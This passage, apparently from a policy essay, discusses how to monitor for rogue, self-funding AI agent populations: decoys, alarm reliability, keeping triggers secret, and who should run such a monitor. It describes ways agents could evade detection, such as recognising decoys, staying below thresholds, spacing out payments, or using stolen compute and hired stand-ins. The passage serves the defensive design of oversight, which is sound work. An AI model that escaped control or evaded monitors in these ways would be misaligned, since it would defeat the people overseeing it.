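The post also raises the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would recognise the decoys and avoid them. Some evidence supports this. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised publicly available decoys in 97% of cases when it had clues about what to look for, and in 19% without them. A decoy that attracts no agents is therefore weak evidence that no capable agents are around. The post replies that decoys are mainly for early, less capable agents, and that more capable ones would waste effort checking for decoys.

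### What should lower concern

An observer also needs to decide beforehand what would count as evidence against the existence of a rogue population. Otherwise every reading can seem alarming, because a high one can be interpreted as growth and a low one as concealment.

The best evidence that a single group is legitimate is a person who can stop its agents and explain what they do. A signed message from the wallet isn't enough, because an agent that holds the key can sign one too. An investigator could ask the owner to stop the agents at a time the investigator chooses, then confirm with the hosting company that the order came from the owner's account. The absence of a warning sign is weaker evidence. In the overlapping example, a group that looks ownerless but buys no anonymous compute has about a 5% chance of being rogue, down from 9%.

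When an alarm covering the whole population stays silent, that is reassuring only if the alarm has reliably caught planted fleets in drills. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a self-funding fleet exists. If the alarm catches 70% of planted fleets, its silence lowers that chance to about 3%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 9%.

Concern about a rise should fall if investigators trace it to an ordinary cause, such as a new product or one operator's campaign, or if most of a random sample of flagged groups turn out to have owners. A drop in the joined measure is less reassuring if it comes just after someone has published the rule or a large compute seller has closed, because the agents may only have changed how they pay.

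### Secret triggers and outside scrutiny

Once agents or their operators know what sets off an alarm, they can try to avoid triggering it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to "skirt precisely below static thresholds", for instance by spacing out their transactions. They argue that monitors should change their measures over time and keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do.

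Outsiders cannot check a secret rule for errors, just as they cannot check Artemis's filter for fake payments, and a company that loses access to its servers because of such an error cannot easily appeal. A secret alarm is also easier to switch off or misuse without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that powerful people, or AI systems, could capture central monitoring bodies.

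A monitor could keep secret only the details that would help an agent avoid detection. It would publish the general method, the error rates, the results of drills and the number of alarms, and give independent auditors the full rule. To show that nobody had altered the rule to fit the results, the monitor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the rule on the day it took effect and the rule itself a year later. Similarly, one reply to the forum post points out that decoy operators can publish how often their decoys are visited without revealing where the decoys are.

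Some signs are also harder to avoid than others. An agent can easily change the size or timing of its payments, but doing without computing power is much harder. An alarm based on compute purchases should therefore remain useful for longer, even if agents know about it. They could still switch to stolen machines or hired stand-ins, but that would take effort or money.

People might also set off the alarm on purpose. Some projects already advertise agents that earn enough to cover their own costs, and a developer seeking publicity could make a wallet look more independent than it is. This is another reason to require a confirmed case before anyone shuts down machines.

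### Who could run it

The data is split among blockchain analytics companies, wallet companies, exchanges, compute sellers and model providers. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the cloud and model-access companies with the most useful data are not the organisations that currently watch for AI safety risks.

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor made up of cooperating organisations and independent of the companies that develop frontier models. Government AI safety institutes would help it obtain data that companies don't publish. They think philanthropic money could pay for the monitor at first, and that securing lasting funding from outside the AI industry is the most valuable single step. Outside funding seems right, because the monitor might one day have to raise an alarm about a developer's own model.

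*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes the closest precedent, a system that tracks publicly available tools for AI agents as part of a collaboration between UK AISI and the Bank of England. The system counted 47 public tool servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. These counts could help forecast legitimate agent commerce, although a published tool may have few users.

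The British project is about financial stability, not rogue agents. Stein suggests that future monitoring could track agents' share of all transactions, which suits that purpose because a payment system becomes more exposed as agents carry out more of its business. That share would be a poor alarm for rogue agents, for the reasons above. Stein also leaves it to future research to determine the levels at which agent activity would become dangerous.

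An institute like UK AISI could run the alarm with a financial regulator, which has experience handling confidential payment data. An analytics company or university could calculate the public part from blockchain records. Compute sellers would send the institute their monthly machine counts. A separate team should run the drills and decoys, so that the analysts who wrote the rule don't also decide whether it works.
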